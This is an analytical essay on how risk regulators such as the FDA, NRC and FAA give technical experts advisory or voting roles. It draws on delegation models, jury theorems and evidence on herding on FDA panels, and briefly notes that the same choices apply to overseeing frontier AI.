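# Advisory and Voting Roles for Technical Experts in Risk Regulators

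## What risk regulators decide and where experts sit

A risk regulator is a public body that decides whether a hazardous product, plant or activity may go ahead, and on what conditions. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medicines, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for reactors and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft. Central banks and financial supervisors do something similar for banks, where the hazard is a failure that spreads. All of these bodies need experts in fields such as pharmacology, neutron physics, metal fatigue or bank funding, but they differ in what they let those experts do. Some ask for experts' advice but can ignore it, while others give experts a vote in the decision or let an engineer sign the finding. Governments that want to oversee frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time,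 have to choose among the same arrangements.

The decision-maker is the person or body whose signature or vote has legal effect. Experts often work close to the decision-maker without holding that authority. Following one application through the process is the easiest way to see where they sit.

### The path of an application

A company that wants to sell a new drug or build a reactor has to make the case itself, so its own scientists and engineers write the first account of the risk. The U.S. Code's *License applications*, the federal statute on reactor licensing, requires the applicant to submit, under oath or affirmation, enough technical detail for the NRC to find that the plant "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Agency staff then check whether the application is complete. The FDA has 60 days to refuse a drug application that is too incomplete to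 review, and this is the first point at which officials can block it.

Staff review comes next and takes up most of the time. At the FDA, chemists, toxicologists, physicians and statisticians each assess their part of the file. Under the drug provisions of the U.S. Code, neither management nor the reviewer may alter a scientific review once it is final. A summary review must also record disagreements within the team and how the team resolved them, and the FDA must publish it, apart from any redactions, within 48 hours of approving the drug. A division or office director who disagrees with the summary has to write a separate review or an addendum. So a staff scientist who thinks a drug is dangerous cannot stop its approval, but can force a superior to overrule the objection in writing. The agency may also hire outsiders to do some of the reviewing, but under the U.S. Code's *Contracts for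 expert review*, the responsible FDA official must go over their recommendations and make the final decision.

Many regulators then consult a committee of outsiders. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, now in the U.S. Code as *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), provides that committees advise and officials decide, unless a statute or presidential directive specifically says otherwise. Whoever creates a committee must make its membership "fairly balanced" in points of view and in the functions it performs, and must protect its advice from inappropriate influence by the appointing authority or special interests. Litigants have disputed what "fairly balanced" requires. Meetings are open to the public by default. The Act does not apply to committees that advise the Federal Reserve.

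Officials have considerable control over advisory committee meetings. A committee may meet only when a designated federal officer calls the meeting or approves it in advance. The officer also approves the agenda, except for committees that advise the President, and may adjourn a meeting at any time in the public interest. An expert panel can therefore be quite independent in its answers but have little say over what it is asked or when it meets.

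The committee's role varies by field. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a standing panel that reports directly to the NRC's commissioners and not to its staff, must review each application to build or operate a commercial reactor, and its report becomes part of the public record. The statute requires a report but not a favourable one, so the committee cannot block a licence by disapproving, though it can presumably delay one until it reports.

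FDA committees, by contrast, often vote. The Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, describes the practice in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). Members vote on questions such as whether the agency should approve a drug, and the agency considers the vote before deciding. Within 90 days of the panel's recommendation, the responsible official must announce a final decision or explain why there is none, and must document the reasons for any decision.

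The FDA can also skip the panel, which limits how much influence panels have. For a drug whose active ingredient it has never approved before, it must either refer the application to a committee or summarise in its action letter why it did not. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that the share of approved drugs that went to a committee fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021.

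One official usually decides whether to approve a drug, and the directors of the FDA's drug review divisions have this power. A commission with several members decides by majority vote instead. Reactor licences also go through a hearing, and the NRC loosened the format of that hearing in *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026). Some decision-makers are technical experts, such as physicians who run review divisions, but a commissioner may come from law or politics.

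Finally, a company that loses, or a group that opposes the product, can challenge the decision in court. Judges check whether the agency followed its statute and gave reasons that the record supports, but they rarely redo the science. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the US Supreme Court upheld the NRC's assumption that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment. The Court held that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Experts have no vote at this stage, but their earlier advice can be used as evidence, and a challenger can argue that an official rejected it without explaining why.

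### How likely is harm, and how much is acceptable?

Every application raises a technical question, how likely and how severe the harm would be, and a value question, how much harm is acceptable and for what benefit. The two are hard to separate, which makes it difficult to leave the first to experts and the second to officials who answer to the public, though that would be a natural division of labour.

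If 3,000 patients take a new painkiller in a trial and none suffers liver failure, the trial does not show that the risk is zero, since a rare harm could easily have missed all of them. If the true risk per patient is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)^3000, or roughly e^(−3000*p*). The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing no cases is about 1 in 1,000. The 5% threshold is a convention. A more cautious statistician who uses 1% gets about 1 in 650, and one who uses 50% gets about 1 in 4,300.

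If a million people take the drug, those standards correspond to roughly 1,000, 1,500 and 230 cases of liver failure. The data and arithmetic are the same each time, so choosing among the figures means judging how bad it would be to understate the danger, compared with keeping a useful painkiller from people in pain. That value judgement comes before anyone asks whether 1,000 cases would be too many. The philosopher Richard Rudner made the general point in 1953 that how much evidence a scientist should demand before accepting a claim depends on how serious a mistake would be.

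Statutory language tends to merge the technical and value questions further. "Adequate protection" in reactor law requires both an estimate of the risk and a view of how much protection is enough. Radiation limits have the same problem. ABC News, in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026), reported that the NRC was proposing to drop a principle that had minimised public exposure for 50 years. The proposal raises the contested technical question of whether very small doses cause cancer, and the value question of how much a plant should spend to avoid a dose that may do nothing. An engineer could support the proposal because of their answer to either question.

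Voting makes it harder to separate experts' technical judgments from their value judgments. When a panel votes yes on "do the benefits outweigh the risks?", one member may think the risk is tiny and another may think it is large but worth taking. The tally does not distinguish them. An official who wanted only technical advice has to look for it in the transcript, and will find it only if the members explained their votes. Researchers use formal models to study how adding a vote affects advice.

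### Five arrangements

An advisory vote is a recorded vote by experts that the decision-maker may lawfully reject. It can still influence the decision. The FDA, for example, says it generally follows its committees' recommendations, though it has no legal duty to do so.

Mandatory referral is a legal rule that the regulator must obtain an expert body's view before it decides. A duty to respond is a legal rule that the decision-maker must answer expert advice, usually in writing and with reasons. I would treat the two together as the full-strength arrangement, but in practice one often applies without the other. Reactor applications must go to the ACRS, but the written-reply rule in the NRC's *Participation by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, as it stood in November 2025, covered the committee's suggestions for new rules, which the Commission had 90 days to answer. The scope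 of ACRS review is also changing. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) carries the agency's announcement of a rule that concentrates the committee on novel and safety-significant issues. The 1972 Act also contains a weak duty to respond. When a presidential committee submits a public report, the President or a delegate has a year to tell Congress what action will follow or why none will.

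A near-binding opinion is one that the decision-maker can reject only through a special procedure, and seldom does. A deciding vote counts towards the legally binding decision. Delegated sign-off means that someone else makes the decision or the technical finding on behalf of the legally responsible body. That person may be a civil servant inside the agency or an engineer employed by the applicant, which are very different arrangements.

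| Arrangement | Drugs | Nuclear | Aviation | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote | FDA advisory committees | Germany's Reactor Safety Commission | FAA's Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee | Market Risk Advisory Committee of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission |
| Mandatory referral with a duty to respond | FDA committees, in part: refer a new active ingredient or give reasons | ACRS | US National Transportation Safety Board (reply only) | European Systemic Risk Board (reply only) |
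| Near-binding opinion | European Medicines Agency's committee for human medicines | No clear case | European Union Aviation Safety Agency, on draft rules | European Banking Authority, on draft technical standards |
| Deciding vote | No clear case | College of commissioners of France's nuclear safety authority | No clear case | Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee |
| Delegated sign-off | FDA division directors | NRC office directors | Manufacturers' engineers who act for the FAA | Regional Federal Reserve Banks that act for the Board of Governors |

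Some of these bodies fit their categories only loosely. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and issues recommendations on its own initiative, but the US Secretary of Transportation must answer them in writing within 90 days. National authorities that receive a recommendation from the European Systemic Risk Board must act on it or justify not doing so. The European aviation and banking agencies draft technical rules that the European Commission adopts, and the Commission may not change the technical content without first consulting the agency. Their drafts set rules for a whole industry, whereas the medicines committee gives an opinion on a single drug.

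No major drug or aircraft regulator seems to give a panel of outside experts the deciding vote on whether a product may go to market. The number of applications is probably part of the reason, since an official can sign off on them faster than a panel can meet to vote on each one. Experts do hold binding votes on reactor licences and bank capital rules, which come up less often and affect more people at once.

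### Three tests

Comparing the arrangements requires some idea of what counts as doing well. Three tests recur in the chapters on particular regulators, and the evidence for each should be specific.

Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the right model of a hazard or on the probabilities of harm. An arrangement for using experts works under these conditions if the decision-maker sees their full disagreement, including the competing models and the ranges, and if the decision can be changed later, for instance through licence conditions or further studies. It fails if the regulator uses a lopsided vote in place of an estimate, leaves dissent out of the record, or keeps its first answer after the evidence has changed.

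Outcomes are weak evidence of whether experts estimated the risk of a rare disaster correctly. Suppose engineers claim that a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and it then runs safely for 20 years. A reactor a hundred times more dangerous would have a 98% chance of the same record. Such estimates therefore have to be judged largely by how people reasoned, which is less satisfying but at least observable.

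A regulator is captured when it is steered away from the public purpose set in law and towards the interests of politicians or those it regulates. The most convincing evidence of capture comes from comparing people who saw the same file. For example, experts with ties to a company may vote for its product more often than colleagues at the same meeting, or a new government's appointees may reverse a position when the data have not changed. A regulator passes this test if such gaps are small and if its officials, when they overrule their advisers, do so in both directions. Agreement with industry does not by itself show capture, because industry is sometimes right.

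GAO found that across 17 meetings of the FDA committees that review opioids, between June 2018 and May 2025, the agency's conflict-of-interest screening led to 15 recusals, one financial waiver and seven authorisations for members whose impartiality might be questioned. The committees averaged about 29 invited members per meeting, so recusals were rare. That could mean that the FDA chose members with few conflicts or that its screening missed some, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

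Lay legitimacy is the acceptance by people without technical training that a decision was made fairly and by someone entitled to make it. People can accept a decision they disagree with, as when a town opposes a reactor but accepts its licence. Evidence of legitimacy would include surveys in which people call the process fair, losing parties who comply without a long fight, and patients who heed a regulator's warnings. Widespread defiance, or a belief that the real decision was made elsewhere, would be evidence against it. Open meetings and public comment periods are not enough, because a regulator can hold many of them without gaining trust. In April 2025, the FDA's commissioner cited low public trust when announcing that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees where statute allowed. Whether that change worked depends on whether trust rose afterwards.

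The feature that lets an arrangement pass one of these tests can make it fail another. A deciding vote and a protected term make an expert harder for a minister to pressure, but also harder for voters to remove.

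## What changes when an adviser gets a vote

An official who takes advice from a biased expert can correct for the bias, but the expert can foresee the correction. If the official lets the expert decide instead, the decision reflects everything the expert knows, along with the bias. Economists have studied this trade-off with small mathematical models since the early 1980s. Research on when a panel's vote is likely to be right began in the eighteenth century.

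### Why a biased expert gives coarse advice

Suppose an official must choose how strict a safety limit should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right setting, θ, depends on how dangerous the product is. The expert knows θ, while the official knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the official chooses *y*, the official's loss is (*y* − θ)², the squared distance from the right setting. The expert prefers a setting higher by *b*, the expert's bias, so the expert's loss is (*y* − θ − *b*)². The bias could come from a financial stake, or from caring more than the official does about one kind of harm. Both sides know *b*, and the official cannot check what the expert says.

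Say *b* is 0.1 and the truth is 0.5. The expert wants a setting of 0.6, and would report 0.6 to an official who believed every report. The official sees this coming and subtracts 0.1, so the expert reports 0.7, and the exact figures soon mean nothing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that useful advice can survive only in a coarse form. The expert can credibly reveal which of several intervals contains the truth, but not where in the interval it lies. The closer the two sides' preferences are, the more the official learns. (Their proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, repaired. The theorem stands.)

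Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) show in *Noisy talk* that when *b* = 0.1, the expert and the official can do no better than use two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The official responds to each with the middle of the interval, 0.15 or 0.65. An expert who knows that the truth is exactly 0.3 would like a setting of 0.4, halfway between those two responses, and so has no reason to prefer either message. The expert prefers the low message when the truth is lower and the high message when it is higher, and so has no reason to lie.

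The upper interval is wider because the expert is tempted to exaggerate, so a high message has to be vague to be believable. *A Numerical Analysis of Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Squintani and Severinov, 2011) restates the general rule that each interval is 4*b* wider than the one below it. Three intervals at *b* = 0.1 would therefore have widths of *w*, *w* + 0.4 and *w* + 0.8, which add up to more than the whole scale.

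### When handing over the decision beats asking

An official who delegates always gets θ + *b*, misses by *b* every time and loses *b*². The loss from advice takes a little more work. An interval of width *w* contains the truth with probability *w* and leaves an average squared error of *w*²/12, so the expected loss is the sum of *w*³/12 over all the intervals. If there are *N* intervals, each 4*b* wider than the last, and they fill the scale, that sum is

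1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The first term is what the official would lose with *N* equal intervals, and the second is the extra loss because the intervals are unequal. The expert can sustain *N* intervals only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1. An official who hears nothing useful has one interval, picks 0.5 and loses 1/12, or about 0.083.

| Expert's bias *b* | Intervals in the best advice | Loss with the best advice | Loss with delegation |
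|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 1 (no useful advice) | 0.083 | 0.090 |

The official does better by delegating in every row except the last. With two or more intervals, the second term of the formula is at least *b*², so whenever the expert can give useful advice, the official would do better to hand over the decision. Advice stops being useful at *b* = 0.25, but delegating remains better than deciding without advice until *b* reaches about 0.289. Beyond that, the official should ignore the expert and pick the middle of the scale.

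Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) showed that, in general, an official should delegate to a better-informed expert unless the conflict between them is large relative to the official's uncertainty. More elaborate communication schemes don't change this much. Blume and colleagues showed that a little random error in the messages can help, because an official who suspects that a low message is a mistake responds with a higher setting, which the expert prefers. At a bias of *b* = 0.1, this error cuts the loss from 0.0308 to 0.0300, and no other communication scheme does better. The loss under delegation is still only a third as large.

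Dessein's result depends on how much of the uncertainty the expert can remove. If the expert's partial knowledge accounts for a share *s* of the variance in θ, delegation beats deciding alone only if *b*² is less than *s*/12. With a bias of 0.1, that knowledge must account for more than 12% of the variance, and with a bias of 0.2, more than 48%. Under deep uncertainty *s* may be small, since nobody has a trusted model of the hazard, but the expert's bias is no smaller. So in this model, the less officials understand a hazard, the more they should leave it to experts, but only if the experts understand it.

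Officials can also hand over the decision but keep a veto, which is roughly how near-binding opinions work. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the official worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Anthony Marino disputes this in *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* (2007), where a veto beats delegation at any level of conflict if it deters the expert from proposing weak projects and such projects are common enough. Deterrence seems plausible for drugs and reactors, where a company that expects a refusal may never apply.

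Many regulatory decisions are also yes-or-no choices rather than settings on a scale. An official who always follows the panel's recommendation has in effect delegated the decision. For yes-or-no decisions, the legal difference between an advisory vote and a deciding vote matters only when the official knows something the panel does not, or wants something different.

Experts with a deciding vote usually sit on a panel. If the members all know the truth but have different biases, majority voting on a scale produces the median member's preferred setting. For example, if five members have biases of −0.2, −0.1, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.4, the median is 0.05 and the loss is only 0.0025, even though two members are badly biased. If the two members with negative biases leave and nobody replaces them, the median rises to 0.3 and the loss to 0.09, which is worse than having no experts. A balanced panel can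 therefore keep the loss small despite considerable individual bias, but whoever controls appointments and recusals can undo the balance without persuading anyone.

### What the model leaves out

In the standard model the expert already knows the answer, but real experts have to find it, and will look harder at some things than at others. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, Deimen and Szalay (2016) let the expert choose what to study. Experts who hold the decision study only what matters to them. Experts who have to persuade an official know that the official will discount one-sided research, so they study what is useful to both. In this model the official always does better by keeping the decision, which reverses the standard model's ranking.

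Argenziano and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. In their model, the expert pays for each experiment, and the official can threaten to ignore advice based on too few. The expert may then run more experiments than the official would have paid for. When they compared arrangements numerically, advice worked best when the expert's bias was low, and delegation worked best only in a fairly narrow middle range. When bias was high, the official did best by doing the research and deciding alone. I think this is the most important qualification for risk regulators, because their power to demand another trial or stress calculation depends on keeping the decision.

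Rare disasters, by contrast, strengthen the case for delegation. Deimen and Szalay (2024) studied a case in which the official bears the cost of adapting to the expert's news, so the two disagree more as the news gets more extreme. A nuclear official who would have to defend shutting down a dozen plants is in a similar position. Greater variance alone made both advice and delegation worse without changing their ranking, but fatter tails, meaning a higher chance of extreme states, made advice worse relative to delegation. This result depends on the expert being able to recognise an extreme state, which engineers often can't do before an accident.

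The official's preferences are also the standard in the model, an assumption that fails if the official is captured. Suppose the public wants θ, a captured official wants θ + 0.3 and the expert wants θ + 0.1. The gap between official and expert is 0.2, so the expert's advice can only indicate which of two intervals contains θ. The public's expected loss is about 0.151, of which 0.061 comes from the coarse advice and 0.09 from the official's own bias. If the expert decides, the loss is 0.01. This is the strongest argument for giving experts a protected vote, and it depends entirely on the expert being less captured than the official.

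Finally, real advisers can show their data. Outsiders can check a trial result or a pressure calculation, and staff reviewers do, so advice is often much more precise than "above 0.3". The model fits best where an expert offers judgement that nobody else can reproduce. A yes-or-no ballot, however, limits even a trustworthy adviser to two messages. At *b* = 0.01, an expert could credibly distinguish seven intervals, for a loss of 0.0033, but with only two messages the loss is 0.021. A vote count alone omits most of what a well-chosen panel knows, which is a good reason to make members explain their votes.

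### Nine voters and one body of evidence

The usual argument for letting a panel vote is that groups make fewer mistakes than individuals. The French mathematician Condorcet expressed this idea as a theorem in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has the same chance, above one half, of choosing correctly. Then the chance that a majority is correct rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

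If nine voters are each right 70% of the time and their votes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. This is the chance of getting at least five heads in nine flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. With 25 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, adding members makes a wrong decision more likely when voters are more often wrong than right. Suppose the panel's evidence is misleading, perhaps because a trial was too short to reveal a slow-acting harm, and each member's chance of being right drops to 40%. The majority is then right about 27% of the time on a panel of nine, and only about 15% of the time on a panel of 25.

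Members can be right or wrong together without influencing one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even voters who never speak to each other share evidence, methods and training, which lead them to the same right or wrong answers. One can restore independence by considering only cases with the same shared evidence, but sometimes that evidence is misleading, and members then do worse than a coin toss. Condorcet's two assumptions, independence and competence, are therefore very hard to satisfy at once.

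Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, showed that when a panel's members all read the same file, the panel's chance of being right cannot exceed the chance that the file points to the truth, however many members it has and however able they are. If the file points to the truth 80% of the time and each member reads it correctly 70% of the time, one member is right 62% of the time, a panel of nine 74%, and a panel of thousands about 80%.

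A unanimous vote is also weaker evidence than it seems when the voters rely on the same file. If nine independent voters are each right 70% of the time, and both answers were initially equally likely, a 9–0 vote makes the odds in favour of the panel's answer about 2,000 to 1. If all nine rely on one file that is misleading one time in five, the odds are about 4 to 1. Dietrich and List proved that, with some bodies of evidence, even a unanimous jury of unlimited size cannot establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In drug and reactor reviews, where the applicant writes the first account of the risk, voters normally share one file.

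Under deep uncertainty, what panel members have in common includes their model of the hazard. If they all learned the same theory of how a reactor core melts, a lopsided vote mostly reflects that shared training. Choosing members from rival schools of thought makes their judgments less correlated, but the tally then partly reflects how many seats the appointing official gave each school. The most useful thing such a panel can produce is probably a list of the models its members hold and what each implies, which is information that a majority vote leaves out.

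### Strategic votes and published votes

So far every member has voted for the answer that looked right to them. The political scientists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks pointed out in 1996 that a rational member might not do this, even if everyone on the panel wants the same outcome. A vote changes the result only when the others are evenly split, so a member should consider what such a split would suggest about the right answer.

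Suppose a nine-member panel can approve a product only unanimously. Each member has a private reading of the evidence that is right 70% of the time, and one member's reading is unfavourable. That member's vote matters only if the other eight voted yes. If they voted honestly, eight readings are favourable and one is not, so the odds that the product is safe are nearly 400 to 1, and the member sensibly votes yes. But if everyone reasons this way, the votes no longer reveal the members' readings. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that, for this reason, requiring juries to be unanimous can lead to more innocent people being convicted, even though the rule seems to protect them.

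Simple majority voting is safer. If the other eight members split 4–4, their readings cancel out and a member's own reading is decisive, so honest voting makes sense. Majority voting still fails when members disagree about how much certainty to demand. Suppose a member would approve a drug only if at least 80% sure it is safe. Even with a favourable reading, a 4–4 split would leave them only 70% sure, so they should vote no whatever their reading.

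When the vote is only advisory, members also have to guess how the official will interpret the tally. A 6–3 result may look less convincing than 9–0. A member who wants approval but has doubts may hide them to avoid weakening the recommendation, much as the single expert was tempted to exaggerate.

Publishing how each member voted lets outsiders test for capture by comparing the votes of members with and without industry ties, and lets officials give more weight to the votes of the relevant specialists. But it may also lead some members to go along with the expected answer to seem competent, or to dissent to seem independent. A company or a minister can also reward a friendly vote once they can see who cast it.

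The order of voting matters more than publication, at least in theory. Suppose members vote aloud, one after another, and the first two vote yes. A third member with an unfavourable reading should also vote yes, because the two favourable readings outweigh it, and so should everyone after that. The result is 9–0, but only two readings support it, and the odds that it is right are about 5 to 1. Researchers have looked for this kind of herding on American drug panels and for changes in dissent on rate-setting committees. Simultaneous secret ballots prevent the copying, though not the errors that come from shared evidence. A panel can vote simultaneously and publish the names afterwards, which loses very little of the benefit of either simultaneous voting or publication.

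### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

The jury theorem applies only to questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on the vote. How likely harm is, a technical question, has such an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a value question, such as how much harm is acceptable, can have one too if society settled a standard beforehand. Statutory phrases like "adequate protection" seldom set such a standard.

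Opponents of giving experts a deciding vote argue that a toxicologist knows better than other people how many livers a drug will damage, but has no special knowledge of how much damage is worth accepting. The people who bear the risk have the strongest claim to decide that, and they can at least vote out the government that appoints the officials. Experts are also unrepresentative of the public because they share a profession, often an employer or a source of grants, and perhaps an unusual tolerance for hazards they work with every day. A deciding vote lets them make a choice about values that is easy to miss because the question looks technical.

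Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, strengthened this argument in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientific advisers to the FDA and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Jasanoff found that advisers not only reported facts but also negotiated with officials over which studies counted and which questions were scientific. Whoever won the argument over whether a question was scientific gained authority over it. In a 2000 paper, the philosopher Heather Douglas showed that the problem extends to the data themselves. Pathologists had examined the same slides of rat livers from a dioxin study on three occasions and reached different tumour counts. However careful they were, borderline slides forced them to choose between risking a false alarm and risking a missed cancer.

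The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book, is the classic attempt to keep the two kinds of judgement apart. Congress had asked for the study after several disputes over possible carcinogens, including saccharin and formaldehyde insulation. The Council's committee distinguished risk assessment, which estimates the harm, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. Warner North, a member of the committee, wrote in the Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that its other main proposals were for agencies to publish a written assessment before they decide, have outside scientists review it, and follow uniform guidelines. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA at the time, wanted a strict separation. In 1983 remarks that appear in the *Regulation* magazine article *The Peril of Risk Assessment* (1991), he insisted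 that assessments rest on scientific evidence and consensus alone, or the public would lose confidence in them.

Assessments of poorly understood hazards contain choices that neither evidence nor consensus can settle, which complicates the view that experts should assess risks, officials should make decisions, and experts therefore need no vote. Suppose a chemical causes tumours in an extra 10% of rats at a high dose, and people receive a thousandth of that dose. If risk is proportional to dose, the chemical gives cancer to one person in 10,000. If risk rises with the square of the dose, the figure is one in 10 million, and if there is a safe threshold it may be zero. Among 10 million exposed people, that means 1,000 cases, one case or none. A study large enough to show which assumption is right would often be impossible to run, so agencies adopt a default, and this apparently statistical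 choice largely settles the outcome. A cautious agency assumes that risk is proportional to dose.

The 1983 committee knew this, and meant its proposed guidelines to settle such defaults in advance and in public. It recommended no radical reorganisation because, as the Council's chairman wrote in the covering letter, the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganising would not fix. Ruckelshaus soon became less confident too, and in 1984 he compared risk data to a captured spy who will say anything if tortured enough.

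So the reply does refute a clean split between facts and values, but it weakens both sides' arguments. Experts can't defend a deciding vote by claiming to handle only the facts, and officials can't defend a purely advisory system by claiming to add all the values themselves, since the estimate they receive already contains some. Douglas's proposal is more useful. Douglas accepts Rudner's point that values may influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but holds that they should never be a reason to believe the evidence points one way. For example, an expert who wants a drug approved may not treat that wish as evidence that the drug is safe.

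A regulator can apply that rule without settling the philosophical question. It can ask members for their estimate under each plausible model, and hold separate votes on the size of the risk and on whether it is acceptable. A legislature can go further and fix the acceptable risk in law, such as one death per million users, before it gives experts a binding vote on whether a product meets the limit. The experts then have less room to substitute their own values. They must still choose how much evidence to require and which model to trust, and a legislature can write rules for those choices only if the hazard is already fairly well understood.

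## Drug advisers in the United States: votes that do not bind

The FDA's drug committees are the best-studied case of an advisory vote. Members vote in public and explain their votes for a transcript, and officials then decide separately, so researchers can compare advice with decisions across hundreds of drugs. The FDA changed its voting procedure in 2007, which let researchers use real panels to test the theory that members copy one another's votes.

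### From referral to vote

The FDA decides which drugs to send to an advisory committee, but if it does not refer a drug with a new active ingredient, it must explain why. According to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*, it has mostly consulted committees on important new types of medicine and on difficult cases, such as a drug in high demand with doubtful benefits. The cases committees review are therefore harder than the FDA's average case.

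*Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covers 88 meetings, in which the median panel had 15 members. About half were temporary members, whom the FDA adds when it needs particular expertise. Most members are doctors or researchers, but many panels also include patient and consumer representatives.

Before the meeting, the company and the FDA's staff prepare briefing papers, and the FDA drafts the questions. Committee members therefore read the staff's view of the evidence before they hear one another's. At the meeting, the company presents its trials, FDA reviewers present their analysis, and committee members question both. FDA rules reserve at least an hour for an open hearing, where members of the public, often patients, speak. The committee then debates each question and votes on it.

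The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) sets out how a vote should run. The chair should draw out every concern beforehand, and the question should not be leading or contain double negatives. Everyone votes at the same time, nowadays by pressing a button, and the names and votes go into the public record. Members may then explain their votes. A chair who wants a vote on a question the FDA has not asked should first clear it with the officials present.

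The FDA ruled out secret ballots because it wanted the public to know which expert held which opinion. In their draft paper *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, Urfalino and Costa connect the choice of open voting with the widespread suspicion that experts collude with drug companies.

Votes depend a good deal on how the question is worded. A member who thinks a drug's benefits outweigh its risks may still think the company has not provided "substantial evidence of effectiveness", the legal standard for approval.

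Officials then weigh the votes, the discussion and their own staff's reviews. They may decide against even a unanimous vote, and they do not have to reply to the committee.

### Did members copy one another?

Until August 2007, the chair of an FDA drug advisory committee called on members one at a time to announce their votes and reasons. Theory predicts that later voters in such a sequence will ignore their own reading of the evidence, and the FDA cited that theory when it switched to simultaneous voting.

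Unanimity became much rarer. In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Chan and Markou collected 1,091 votes from 563 drug and device meetings between 1999 and 2016. About 45% of votes were unanimous before the change and 26% after it. After adjusting for differences in the products, the questions and the make-up of the panels, they estimated a smaller fall, from 45% to 32%.

Newham and Midjord (2019) used the same change in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* to estimate how often panelists copied earlier votes. They estimated that about half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, but that only about 9% of the sequential votes were herd votes. The second figure is lower because a willing panelist copies only when their own assessment differs from the votes already cast.

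Chan and Markou think that copying explains the smaller part of the fall in unanimity. They argue that members who must vote before hearing their colleagues' votes and explanations have more reason to find out during the debate what the others know. To test this, they turned the words of each transcript into points in a 100-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together, and used the spread of the points to measure how widely the discussion ranged. The spread grew after 2007. Members also shared the speaking time more equally and directed more of their questions to one another. The wider discussion accounted for about 52% of the fall in unanimity.

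The remaining effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but this is weak evidence against copying because the estimate was very imprecise and nearly as large as the effect of discussion. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, an older study of heart-device panels, also suggests that discussion influences votes. If members simply copied earlier votes, most dissenters would be among the early voters, but in the study members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even in meetings with simultaneous voting. One explanation is that early speakers shape what the majority believes, which simultaneous voting cannot prevent.

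Whether the advice improved is harder to establish. Among new drugs that a panel recommended and the FDA approved, companies later withdrew, for safety or efficacy reasons, 6 of 70 from the period of sequential voting and 5 of 145 from the period after it. Of the drugs that started without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, 14 of 43 from the earlier period and 6 of 68 from the later period eventually acquired one. Newer drugs have had less time for problems to emerge. After Chan and Markou adjusted for that, the fall in warnings was still statistically significant, but the fall in withdrawals was not.

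Every committee switched on the same day, so there is no control group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules at about the same time. The paper's figures also imply that the share of drugs with a boxed warning from the outset rose from 39% to 53%. Panels may have become better at spotting dangers, or the FDA may have started issuing warnings sooner.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

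Two large studies seem to contradict each other on whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers when they disagree. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined all 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, on devices as well as drugs. The FDA's final action differed from the advice in 22% of them, and in three quarters of those cases the FDA was stricter. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) studied prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA followed 262 of 298 votes (88%), but when it departed from a vote on a first approval, it was usually more lenient.

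Most of this is due to the studies' different counting rules. Zhang and colleagues looked at what the FDA had done within a year of the meeting. Daval and colleagues looked both at one year and as of 30 November 2022, more than twelve years after the earliest votes. Their results for first approvals depend heavily on which date is used.

| | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
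| Panel voted yes, FDA approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Panel voted no, FDA did not approve | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 (73%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

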